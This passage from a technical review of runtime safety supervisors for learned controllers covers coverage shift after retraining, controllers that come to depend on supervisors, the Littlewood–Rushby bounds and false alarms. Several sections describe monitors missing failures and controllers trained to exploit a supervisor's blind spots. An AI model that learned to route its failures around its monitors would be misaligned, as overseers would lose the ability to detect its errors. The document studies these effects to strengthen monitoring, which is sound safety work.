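Retraining does not always lower coverage, and the vehicle can crash less often even when coverage falls. From C1 to C2, the controller's crash rate in default traffic nearly halved and coverage stayed at 0.76, so the coverage measured with C1 would still have been accurate for C2. From C1 to C5, coverage fell, but the vehicle crashed less often in every condition, and its crash rate in default traffic dropped from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre.

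Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by kind, so we can only infer why C5's crashes were harder to prevent. If C5 had simply eliminated some of C2's failures and left the rest unchanged, the vehicle would have become safer, which it did not. C5 may have made new mistakes. It may also have met new demands, because each run ended at the first crash and a controller that goes longer without crashing reaches parts of the route that an earlier version did not reach.

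Even C5, without the supervisor, crashed about once every 3.5 km in default traffic, so the car was far from roadworthy. Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect can occur, but does not show how common it is in real vehicles. They give no confidence intervals, and all five checkpoints come from one course of training. The difference between 0.120 and 0.125 in default traffic may well be due to chance. Coverage fell by between 0.14 and 0.19 from C2 to C5 in each condition, which is harder to attribute to chance. That fall also agrees with the finding of van der Meulen and colleagues that simple checks were most effective on unreliable programs.

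The replay also excluded accidents caused by the supervisor. C5 set off slightly fewer false alarms than C2 in all four conditions, so a simulation that included these accidents might have narrowed the gap between the two controllers.

### A robot arm whose remaining failures are harder to see

Guan and colleagues traced a similar change to its cause using a simulated robot arm that places a 4 cm cube in a tray. Their supervisor is a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about pictures, rather than a rule-based system. It classifies each attempt as a success or failure from one image of the final state, taken by a low camera in front of the tray. It cannot intervene, so its miss rate measures only detection.

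The failure under study is a hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube above the tray floor when the attempt ends. The controller is a script that draws its settings, such as the release height, from a probability distribution. In each round, the arm makes 100 attempts. The training procedure keeps the attempts that the simulator confirms as successes and fits the distribution to their settings. It doesn't use the supervisor's verdicts, so it doesn't reward the controller for deceiving the supervisor.

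Guan and colleagues compared this procedure with no training and with refitting the distribution to every attempt, successful or not. They ran each condition with 20 random seeds and 500 attempts per seed. The percentages below are averages over seeds.

| | No training | Refit to all attempts | Refit to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
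| Miss rate on hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Missed hovers as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on successes made the arm much more reliable and left far fewer undetected hovers, but the supervisor missed half of the hovers that still occurred, mostly because of the tray. The tray's rim is 20 mm above its floor, and when the cube hangs below the rim, the tray wall can hide the gap under the cube from the front camera. Without training, the supervisor missed 431 of 499 hovers below the rim and 66 of 1,093 above it. After training on successes, it missed 82 of 91 below the rim and 4 of 84 above it.

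The miss rate within each height class hardly changed, but the share of hovers below the rim rose from 31% to 52%. Applying the untrained controller's miss rates for the two classes to the new mix predicts an overall miss rate of 48%. The observed rate, pooled over all seeds, was 49%. Both kinds of hover became rarer, as failures did in version 2 of the car, so the supervisor missed fewer failures even though its coverage fell.

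The refit-only condition separates the effect of the fitting procedure from the effect of learning to succeed. Refitting to all attempts did not change task success but raised the miss rate by 10.3 percentage points. Refitting to only the successful attempts raised it by another 8.6 points. More than half of the total increase came from refitting itself, which replaced an even spread of heights with an uneven one. Hovers below the rim rose from 499 to 795 in 10,000 attempts, and missed hovers rose 45%, from 497 to 721. A developer who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed this increase.

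The original diagnostic set, a fixed set of test images, had not revealed the problem. For this task and camera, all of its hovers were above the rim, and the supervisor had accepted none of the failures. Guan and colleagues later placed cubes on both sides of the boundary in 40 scenes. The supervisor accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

The central result holds for one model, one task and one camera position. Each seed supplied only 4 to 15 hovers after training on successes, and the overall increase of 18.9 points has a 95% interval of 9.7 to 28.1. The controller's design may also have contributed to the increase. It uses the same height setting whether or not the gripper opens, so a controller that learns to release the cube lower also hovers lower when it fails to release. A neural network might not link the two heights. A supervisor rule that relied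 on the same camera would be affected by the same hidden gap, but one that read the position of the gripper's fingers would not.

### Supervisors that change along with the controller

A development team could revise the supervisor each time it revises the controller. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied an automated version of this. AI agents wrote programs that carry out a task without calling an AI model at every step, along with runtime checks on the assumptions behind the programs' rules. The agents improved the programs over many rounds. A new version replaced the old one only if it performed the task better, and the process did not measure the quality of the checks.

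Cao and colleagues froze each finished program with its checks and changed its environment. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten episodes, and the checks missed that failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than half of the episodes. For programs written by the coding agent Codex, the miss rates were:

| Task | Failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 168 | 52% |
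| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 22 | 55% |
| Adjusting the capacity of a simulated online service | 25 | 64% |
| AppWorld, compiling reports from several applications | 28 | 89% |
| Craftax, a survival game | 8 | 0% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%.

A correct check can miss a failure if the event it tests stops happening. In the game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the program had nothing to check and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero.

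This is a gap in coverage exposed by a change in the environment, not coverage shift, because the program stayed the same. The study does make one comparison between successive versions. Over three generations of the programs for the online service, the miss rate fell from 95% to 79% to 64%. The agents had revised the checks along with the programs, so the supervisor can improve with the controller if both change.

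The instructions made a larger difference. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back to repair the program. Codex then wrote new programs, and its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed between 84% and 100% of failures. All 16 of the new Codex programs for Seaquest checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Without that check, they would have missed 70% of the failures.

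A car's supervisor cannot use this remedy directly. It has to act before a collision, whereas a check on rescues can wait until several rescues have failed to happen. The supervisor would need an earlier sign of trouble that does not depend on how the controller goes wrong.

Another approach is to let the supervisor keep learning. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) refits the last step of a robot's failure monitor after every episode, using the episode's outcome. On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, the updated monitor ranked failures better than a frozen copy after unannounced changes in task or controller version. In simulation, it did modestly better on four of five test suites.

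That monitor only observes the robot, and its updates require the outcome of every episode. When a supervisor stops the robot, there is no way to observe how the episode would have ended, so the supervisor can't be updated from that outcome. If the supervisor changed after every episode, engineers also could no longer analyse its rules once and rely on them afterwards.

### Controllers trained with the supervisor switched on

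Many developers keep the supervisor active while the controller is learning, so that the controller does not wreck the robot by trial and error. During this training, the supervisor's interventions make the controller's dangerous actions harmless. If the controller comes to rely on these interventions, its own failure rate, meaning how often it would fail without the supervisor, may be very high.

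Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They evaluated the finished controllers with the supervisor on and off, and found that controllers sometimes become dependent on it. In one set of two-dimensional docking trials, success fell from 92% with the supervisor to 34% without it. The corresponding pendulum controllers succeeded every time with or without it. Even within one training setup, dependence varied with the random seed.

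Penalizing the controller for each intervention made it less likely to depend on the supervisor. With the penalty, controllers for three-dimensional docking succeeded in 89% of trials with the supervisor and 92% without it. In two-dimensional docking, success still fell from 73% to 46% without the supervisor. Hamilton and colleagues had the best results with a supervisor that checks a precomputed safe set and switches to a backup controller at the last moment. They think it leaves the learner more freedom to explore than a filter does.

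Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, varied the penalty on the filter's corrections for a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The drone earned up to 250 points for staying close to the path. With a light penalty, it scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. With a penalty 100 times as heavy, it scored 210.7 both with and without the filter. Every controller still broke safety limits when the filter was off, but heavier penalties led to fewer violations.

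*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports an extreme case. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles. After training with a standard learning algorithm and an active safety filter, they collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper explains that the filter turns many different unsafe commands into the same safe one during training, and the algorithm attributes the good result to the unsafe command that the controller proposed. The filter also prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to get out of one.

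Gadipudi and colleagues dealt with both problems. Training the controller only on the commands that the robots actually carried out reduced collisions to 8.0% of episodes. They then generated artificial near-collisions, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the controller to imitate those responses, which reduced collisions to zero in the training setting. With 16 robots instead of three, the same controller collided in 7.0% of episodes, while controllers that had not been trained to imitate the filter collided in every episode.

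A controller's dependence on its supervisor does little harm if the supervisor is always present and always works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter in both stages as critical, because the controller learns to cooperate with it and avoid needless overrides.

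Some experiments support training the controller and supervisor together. *FAITH* (2026) learns both the filter and the controller, and removing the filter's effect from the controller's training lowered task performance and slightly reduced safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a drone trained without a filter or a penalty lost about a tenth of its score when they added the filter afterwards.

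The proof of optimal performance requires a filter that never lets the system leave the safe set. A supervisor with a measured coverage of 0.76 does not guarantee this, so a controller that learns to rely on it can raise coverage while making the car more dangerous. Suppose that version 1 of the car had learned to rely on emergency braking and had 980 frontal failures in 10,000 trips instead of 80, with the same 20 side failures. The supervisor would stop 886 of the 1,000 failures, so coverage would rise from 0.76 to 0.89, but crashes would also rise, from 24 to 114.

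### Training on the supervisor's verdicts

Penalising interventions counters this dependence, but may shift coverage in the other direction. *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (2022), for example, pairs a learned controller with a rule-based one and penalises the learner whenever the rule-based one has to act. This penalty gives the learner no signal about failures that the rules don't catch. In the car example, if the supervisor acts only on the failures it stops, the penalty would apply to 90% of frontal failures and 20% of side failures. Training would then mainly remove the frontal ones, as in version 2. If the controller learned to avoid the penalty by swerving instead of braking late, it would replace well-covered failures with poorly covered ones.

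Terrosi and colleagues left open whether training the controller on the supervisor's alerts would reduce the supervisor's coverage further. The experiments with docking spacecraft, drones and robot teams do not answer this question. They measured how much controllers depended on supervisors designed to enforce every constraint, so they do not show how an imperfect supervisor's coverage changes.

Guan and colleagues come closer in additional experiments, where they let a vision-language model choose which attempts the robot arm learned from, so failures the model mistook for successes entered the training data. Of the eight combinations of model, task and camera they tried, seven had a known blind spot. In six of those seven, training still reduced the failures that fell in the blind spot. It usually removed fewer of them than training on the simulator's verdicts did.

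In the seventh, a smaller model judged the tray task from the front camera, and training increased the failures that model tended to miss, which left the cube on the table behind the tray. In a later run of the same combination, these failures made up 15.4% of the final attempts, and task success was 75.8%.

Guan and colleagues then repeated the training with the model's verdicts shuffled among the successes and, separately, among the failures. Each batch had the same number of wrong verdicts as before, but they were no longer concentrated on one kind of failure. The share of attempts that ended with the cube behind the tray fell to 1.2%, and task success rose to 92.8%. The effect of shuffling varied and was clear in only four of the eight combinations. Where it was large, the damage had come mostly from the concentration of the supervisor's errors on one kind of failure, and a single miss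 rate does not show that concentration.

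## Bounds for a supervisor that may be free of faults

A supervisor's coverage changes with the controller because the supervisor catches some kinds of failure and misses others. A supervisor with no faults would catch every kind, so its coverage would stay the same if the controller were retrained. Engineers cannot be certain that a supervisor has no faults, but if it is small and they have analysed it thoroughly, they may be able to estimate the probability that it has one. Littlewood and Rushby proved that engineers may multiply this probability by the controller's failure probability to bound the probability that both fail, which they may not do with the supervisor's miss rate.

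The problem arose in the early 1990s during the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two shutdown systems can stop the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its builders might have claimed that it had no design faults, and a regulator might have accepted this as highly probable but not certain. There was no established way to combine such a probability with the primary system's failure rate.

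Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* gives another reason to ask about faults instead of failure rates. Most work on safety-critical software consists of reviews, analyses and proofs that examine the program as a whole. It is hard to say how many failures per hour an additional proof prevents, but easier to argue that the proof raises the probability that the program never fails.

### Why the two probabilities can be multiplied

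Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail, however long it is used. A failure is a violation of a critical safety property of the system. Departing from a detailed specification does not count as a failure, because the specification may be wrong.

In their notation, pA is the probability that the controller fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB is the probability that the supervisor is imperfect. Because a given supervisor either has a fault or does not, they follow Eckhardt and Lee in imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. pB is the share of these programs that contain at least one fault.

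On any demand, the controller either succeeds or fails, and the supervisor is either perfect or imperfect. Leaving induced accidents aside, the system is safe whenever the controller succeeds, and also whenever the supervisor is perfect. An accident therefore requires a controller failure and an imperfect supervisor. An imperfect supervisor may still catch many failures, but Littlewood and Rushby assume that it catches none. This can only overstate the danger, so

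P(system failure) ≤ P(controller fails and supervisor is imperfect) = P(controller fails | supervisor is imperfect) × pB.

The last step is to replace the conditional probability with pA. A supervisor's imperfection is a permanent property, the same on every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether the next demand is a difficult one. Once pA is known, the probability that the controller fails on that demand is pA whether or not the supervisor has a fault. The result is

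P(system failure) ≤ pA × pB.

This step would not work with supervisor failures, because a failure on one demand suggests that the demand is difficult for the controller too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate the difference with two urns. The first urn holds all possible demands, and the ones on which the first component fails are black. The second holds all the programs that the development process could have produced for the second component, and the unsatisfactory ones are black. Drawing a program from the second urn does not affect which demand is drawn from the first.

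The bound has no covariance term because it already assumes the worst case, in which a faulty supervisor mishandles every demand on which the controller fails. As a result, the bound is no lower for a faulty supervisor that mitigates some of the controller's failures. The supervisor in the earlier example with easy and hard demands mitigated 57% of controller failures, but because it is known to be imperfect, pB is 1 and the bound is the controller's own failure probability, 0.0029.

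When a whole fleet runs the same supervisor, the product bounds the average number of accidents, but the actual number could be very different. If pA and pB are both 10⁻³, the bound is one accident in a million demands. The supervisor is perfect with probability 0.999, and then there are no accidents of this kind, but with probability 0.001 it has a fault, and a million demands could lead to about a thousand accidents.

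Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers cannot replace perfection with a more modest property, such as having a valid proof of correctness. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but the program can still fail on some demand if the specification is wrong. The proof is evidence for perfection and helps to determine how small a value of pB is credible.

### What the assessor does not know

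So far, pA and pB have been known numbers, and the only uncertainty has been aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict the next toss. An assessor, who judges whether the system is safe enough, also has epistemic uncertainty, because they don't know the values of pA and pB. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates.

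The assessor therefore has to average pA × pB over all the values that seem possible, which can reintroduce dependence. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the problem well or badly. If they understood it well, pA and pB are both 2 × 10⁻⁴. If they understood it badly, both are 1.8 × 10⁻³. Each averages 10⁻³, so the product of the averages is 10⁻⁶. But the average of the products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁶, because high values of pA and pB occur together.

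Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links come only from something common to both components, such as a misread requirement or a shared mechanism. If the controller fails more often at night, they see no reason for an assessor to doubt the supervisor's proof, which covers night and day equally. Zhao and colleagues are less sure, because seeing one component fail may suggest that the whole problem is difficult and so lower confidence in the other. This seems a reasonable worry for road traffic. Repeated failures by the network in an unusual kind of scene may alert the assessor to scenes that the people who wrote the rules didn't think of either. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a later exposition of the argument, also considers it unlikely that beliefs about the two components are independent, but accepts that common causes are the only plausible source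 of the dependence.

Littlewood and Rushby put all of this dependence into a third number, C, the assessor's probability that a common fault exists. They assume that if it does, the controller fails on every demand and the supervisor is useless. If it does not, the assessor's beliefs about the two components are independent, and their averages, PA and PB, can be multiplied. This gives

P(system failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

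In an earlier version of Littlewood and Rushby's paper, C is 10⁻⁵ and both PA and PB are 10⁻³. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 0.99999 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The 2012 version uses a more cautious 10⁻² for PB. The table compares these choices with a more ambitious one.

| PA | PB | PA × PB | Bound with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
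| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

From the second row to the third, the product becomes a hundred times smaller, but the bound falls by only 9%. C is added to the product, so no improvement to either component can bring the bound below C.

Reducing C is difficult because it represents doubts about the requirements and other matters above the level of either component. Assessors in the UK commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for common faults alone, but they prefer 10⁻⁵ so that C also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs. They suggest the resulting floor could mean either that people should distrust claims of much higher reliability or that a single number is too crude for cases that require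 such reliability.

### Evidence for perfection

Testers can estimate PA down to about 10⁻⁴ by running the component on demands drawn at random from the operational profile. Engineers estimate PB mainly by analysis. Littlewood and Rushby show how a PB of 10⁻³ might be divided among the possible sources of error in a formally verified supervisor, one with a computer-checked proof. Most of it covers the possibility that engineers translated the requirements wrongly into mathematics, or that the model they verified differs from the code that runs. About 10⁻⁴ covers the possibility that the proof software accepted a false theorem. If a final test reveals a single failure, the supervisor can no longer be claimed to be perfect and has to be replaced entirely.

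These values are judgements. In the 2012 version, Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, which is why they chose 10⁻² for their example.

Tests without failures provide surprisingly weak support for perfection. Zhao and colleagues recall their earlier finding that, for an assessor who can state only a few prior beliefs, confidence in perfection need not rise even after infinitely many successful tests. A supervisor with a minute failure probability would probably produce the same record. They therefore propose a weaker claim, that the supervisor is "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some small number ε. If pB is now the probability that the supervisor is not quasi-perfect, then

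P(system failure) ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The first term does not contain pA, because a quasi-perfect supervisor can fail, and its few failures might fall on the demands that the controller mishandles. For a reactor with about two demands a year over 50 years, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails. With pA and pB at 10⁻³, the bound is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, about a hundred times the bound for a possibly perfect supervisor. A car fleet whose supervisors face a million demands would need an ε of about 10⁻⁸ for the same 99% chance. The first term would then be negligible, but the claim about the supervisor would be much harder to support.

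The 2012 version also reports a method, developed by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, that avoids C. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to at most 15%, whatever the dependence between them. The average failure probability could still be much higher. It would be about 0.05 if the 5% doubt about the controller stood for a system that always fails.

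### Continuous operation

A shutdown system waits for demands, whereas a driving network steers all the time. For such systems, Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with a failure rate. Their supervisor is a monitor that raises an alarm when the operating component violates a safety property, and the bound is

rate of undetected failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

FA is the assessor's estimate of the operating component's failure rate per hour. PB1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure. M1 is the rate of failures caused by mechanisms that both components share, such as sensors. Unnecessary alarms need a separate term. The proof is the same as before, with a short interval of time in place of a demand.

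Littlewood and Rushby believe this version avoids the floor set by C. The operating component follows its software requirements, while the monitor checks properties taken directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. They consider these tasks different enough for an assessor's beliefs about them to be independent. M1 has the same place in the formula as C, but engineers can reduce M1 by giving the components separate sensors and mechanisms.

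The formula counts only undetected failures, and the monitor relies on another system to respond to its alarm. For a car, the formula bounds the accident rate only if the claim of perfection covers recovery as well as detection. Otherwise, engineers have to add the failures that the supervisor detects but that still lead to accidents.

### The A340 that ran short of usable fuel

A monitor can check whether each component does what its specification requires, or whether the system as a whole is safe. Littlewood and Rushby use an incident from 8 February 2005 to show why the choice matters. An Airbus A340-600 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines lost power over Europe. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Air Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, states that the pilots tried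 to transfer fuel manually, diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

Two computers on this aircraft control fuel transfer between tanks. They compare their condition, and the healthier one takes charge. Both had known faults that night, though each still met the minimum requirements for flight. The computer in charge calculated the right pump commands but could not send them. The AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2014) suggests that it did not hand over to the other computer because the health comparison may have rated that one as worse.

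A separate unit measured the fuel and generated a warning when the level in a tank fell too low. But the computer that displays warnings to the crew did not show this one unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suppose that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has better data. The backup warning thus depended on the same mistaken criterion for a healthy computer as the system it was meant to check.

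A monitor that only compared each component with its own requirements might have found nothing wrong, because the error lay in the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby would have the monitor check whether the fuel is distributed acceptably among the tanks, a property that belongs in the aircraft's safety case. Such a check could also have warned the crew early. According to FlightGlobal, automatic transfer from the centre tank stopped three hours into the flight, with 5,300 kg of fuel still in the tank. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* lists a recommendation that low-fuel warnings be independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel.

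The gap between the car and whatever is ahead is the driving supervisor's equivalent of fuel distribution. A check that the network's path is smooth and complete could pass while the car is heading for a lorry.

### Failures outside the rules

The controller in the formula can be a neural network, as the bound does not require it to be simple or understandable. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a learned model's failure probability as the long-run share of incorrect responses to inputs drawn from real use. Counting only the responses that would end in an accident gives pA. The claim of possible perfection has to be about the supervisor, because failures of learned models are too easy to find for such a claim about them to be credible, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled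 Safety Critical Systems* (2023).

The supervisor's side is harder because a braking rule can be perfect in the sense that it always triggers when the gap is too short, and still do nothing when the car drifts sideways into a cyclist. Littlewood and Rushby considered including the choice of properties in the probability of perfection, but decided against it because a property is only a model of the danger it is supposed to indicate, and may fit some situations better than others. They call this fit "fidelity", and because it varies from one demand to the next, it has to be measured as a reliability. On the A340, for example, low fuel in the engine tanks had poor fidelity as a sign that the fuel system was malfunctioning.

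Their answer keeps the theorem intact but leaves part of the accident rate outside it. The remedy is to divide the controller's failures into those that violate a checked property and those that do not. Possible perfection helps only with the first group. Failures in the second group all become accidents, unless the supervisor happens to intervene for some other reason. Therefore

accident rate ≤ M1 + (failure rate inside the rules × PB1) + failure rate outside the rules.

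Suppose a controller fails 10⁻⁴ times per hour, not counting failures from shared mechanisms, and 10% of these failures violate none of the rules. The supervisor has a fault with probability 10⁻³, and its recoveries always work if it has no faults. Shared mechanisms cause 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour.

| Source of accidents | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the rules | 9 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 0.009 × 10⁻⁵ |
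| Failures outside the rules | 10% of 10⁻⁴ | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared mechanisms | | 0.100 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 1.109 × 10⁻⁵ |

About 90% of the total comes from failures that the rules don't cover. An engineer who applied the formula to all the controller's failures would get 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. Further proof work on the existing rules that reduced PB1 from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ would lower the total by less than 1%. Adding a rule that halves the uncovered share would lower it by about 45%, provided that the larger supervisor is no more likely to contain a fault.

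The uncovered share has to be estimated from observed failures, and like coverage, it can change when the controller is retrained. The supervisor's possible perfection removes the problem of coverage shift only for failures that the rules address.

### Shared sensors and learned perception

Even a supervisor with faultless rules gives the wrong answer when its sensor reports that a blocked road is clear. If the controller uses the same sensor, one bad measurement can make both fail. In an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, an algorithm on an Airbus A330 failed to filter out false spikes in the data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Littlewood and Rushby cite the accident as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are diverse.

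M1 covers such events, but its value in the example is hard to achieve. With 10⁻⁴ other controller failures per hour, an M1 of 10⁻⁶ means only about one controller failure in a hundred comes from something that also disables the supervisor. Separate sensors don't guarantee this, because causes such as heavy spray can disable both components even though they share no hardware, and the analyst has to count those failures too. If the proportion were one in ten, shared causes would contribute about as many accidents as the failures outside the rules.

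Some dangers are hard to detect without a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and guarding them at runtime. They also concede that the guard may have to use AI, because perception is difficult without it. Given what Bensalem and colleagues observe about learned models, nobody could credibly call such a guard possibly perfect. PB1 would then be 1, and the supervisor would get no credit under the formula.

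Engineers could limit this problem by separating the guard's perception from its rules. The rule that compares the gap with the stopping distance may still be perfect. Engineers would treat errors by the network that measures the gap as a separate term and estimate it from tests, like any other miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research into checkers that use AI but are built differently from the system they check and come with evidence that they fail less often. Such a checker would make the term smaller, but it could still fail on the same demands as the controller, so its contribution again depends on the covariance.

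### A controller trained against the supervisor

If the controller was trained with the supervisor active, the choice of supervisor affects the controller, unlike in the urn picture. Suppose that training rewards speed and penalises only interventions, and that a supervisor has a fault with probability 10⁻³. Training with a perfect supervisor produces a controller that fails once in 10,000 demands. A faulty supervisor does not intervene in certain risky manoeuvres, so the controller learns to use them and fails once in 100 demands.

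The probability that the supervisor is faulty and the controller fails on the same demand is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. Averaged over supervisors with and without a fault, the controller's failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying this average by the 10⁻³ probability of a faulty supervisor gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 90 times too low because the supervisor's fault makes the controller more likely to fail.

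Developers can largely avoid this error by testing the finished controller with the supervisor switched off, and by identifying its failures without using the supervisor's log. Once they know this controller's failure probability, learning that the supervisor has a fault again gives them no information about whether the controller will fail on the next demand. If the tests give a figure closer to 10⁻² than to 10⁻⁴, the assessor should also consider a fault in the supervisor more likely and raise PB.

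Training may instead leave the number of failures unchanged but move them to the demands that a faulty supervisor misses. The bound allows for this because it assumes that a faulty supervisor misses everything. It does not allow for training that moves failures to situations the rules do not cover. If penalising interventions halved the controller's failure rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour but raised the share of failures not covered by the rules from 10% to 40%, the bound on the accident rate would almost double, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

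## False alarms and accidents caused by the supervisor

The bounds above leave out induced accidents, which the supervisor causes by intervening when it should not. Let f be the number of controller failures per trip, c the supervisor's coverage, a the number of false alarms per trip, and q the chance that a false alarm causes an accident. The system's unmitigated and induced accidents then add up to f(1 − c) + aq per trip. Without the supervisor there would be f accidents per trip, so the supervisor makes the car safer only if

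fc > aq.

The left side is the number of accidents the supervisor prevents per trip, and the right side is the number it causes. Dividing both sides by a gives the break-even value of q, which is the number of accidents prevented per false alarm.

### Why a better controller leaves less room for false alarms

In the earlier example of a retrained car, the same supervisor prevented 76 accidents in 10,000 trips with version 1 of the controller and 15 with version 3. Suppose that there were also 500 false alarms with each version. The break-even value of q is then 76/500, or 15.2%, with version 1, and 15/500, or 3%, with version 3. If 5% of false alarms actually cause an accident, the results are:

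| Accidents in 10,000 trips | Version 1 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the supervisor | 100 | 40 |
| Prevented by the supervisor | 76 | 15 |
| Unmitigated | 24 | 25 |
| Induced | 25 | 25 |
| Total with the supervisor | 49 | 50 |

The supervisor halves the number of accidents with version 1 and raises it by a quarter with version 3. Retraining removed most of the accidents the supervisor could prevent but none of its false alarms.

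Higher coverage would help only up to a point, because even a supervisor that stopped all 40 of version 3's failures would break even at 8%. If the false alarm rate stays the same while the controller keeps improving, any supervisor whose false alarms sometimes cause accidents will eventually do more harm than good. Retraining may also change the false alarm rate, so a team has to count false alarms again after each retraining.

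It is also easy to get q wrong, because it is an average over false alarms, not trips. Suppose that needless braking causes an accident 10% of the time in heavy traffic and 0.5% of the time elsewhere, and that 10% of trips are in heavy traffic. Weighting by trips gives a q of 1.45%, or about 7 induced accidents from 500 false alarms, and the supervisor appears worth keeping even with version 3. But other cars cut in more often in heavy traffic, which shortens the gap ahead and triggers the braking rule. If 300 of the 500 false alarms happen in heavy traffic, they cause 30 accidents and the other 200 cause one. The total of 31 is twice as many as the supervisor prevents with version 3.

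### Accidents of different severity

Counting accidents gives a dented bumper the same weight as a pedestrian's death. Multiplying each side of the condition by the average harm of the accidents on that side accounts for severity. If each accident that the supervisor prevents would have done ten times the harm of an induced one, the break-even value of q with version 3 rises from 3% to 30%, and the supervisor becomes worth having. On a motorway, the induced accidents might be the more harmful ones, since an unexpected stop in fast traffic can be worse than the minor collision it was meant to avoid.

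Littlewood and Rushby include such weights in a formula for the risk of a monitored system. They distinguish failures of omission, where the monitor does not act on a real failure, from failures of commission, where it acts without need. Their bound is

risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F_A × P_B1) + c₂ × (M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2).

The first bracket is the rate of undetected failures from the previous section, and c₁ is the cost of one such failure. In the second bracket, P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can make it act needlessly, and F_B2 is the rate at which it does so if it has one. M₂ is the rate of needless actions caused by mechanisms the monitor shares with the controller, such as sensors, and c₂ is the cost of one needless action.

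An omission requires both a controller failure and a faulty monitor, so the controller's low failure rate helps keep the first bracket small. A needless action depends on the monitor alone and can happen at any moment of normal operation. Littlewood and Rushby therefore think that a P_B1 of 10⁻³ is enough to reduce the risk from omissions significantly, but that P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ unless a needless action does little harm. They expect a long series of tests without a false alarm to support an F_B2 of around 10⁻³.

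With the values used earlier for shared mechanisms, controller failures and monitor faults, the first bracket is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose M₂ is 10⁻⁶ and F_B2 and P_B2 are both 10⁻³, so the second bracket is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If a needless action does as much harm as an undetected failure, false alarms account for almost two thirds of the risk. If it does a hundredth as much harm, they account for less than 2%. Reducing P_B2 to 10⁻⁶ would only halve the second bracket, because M₂ would remain.

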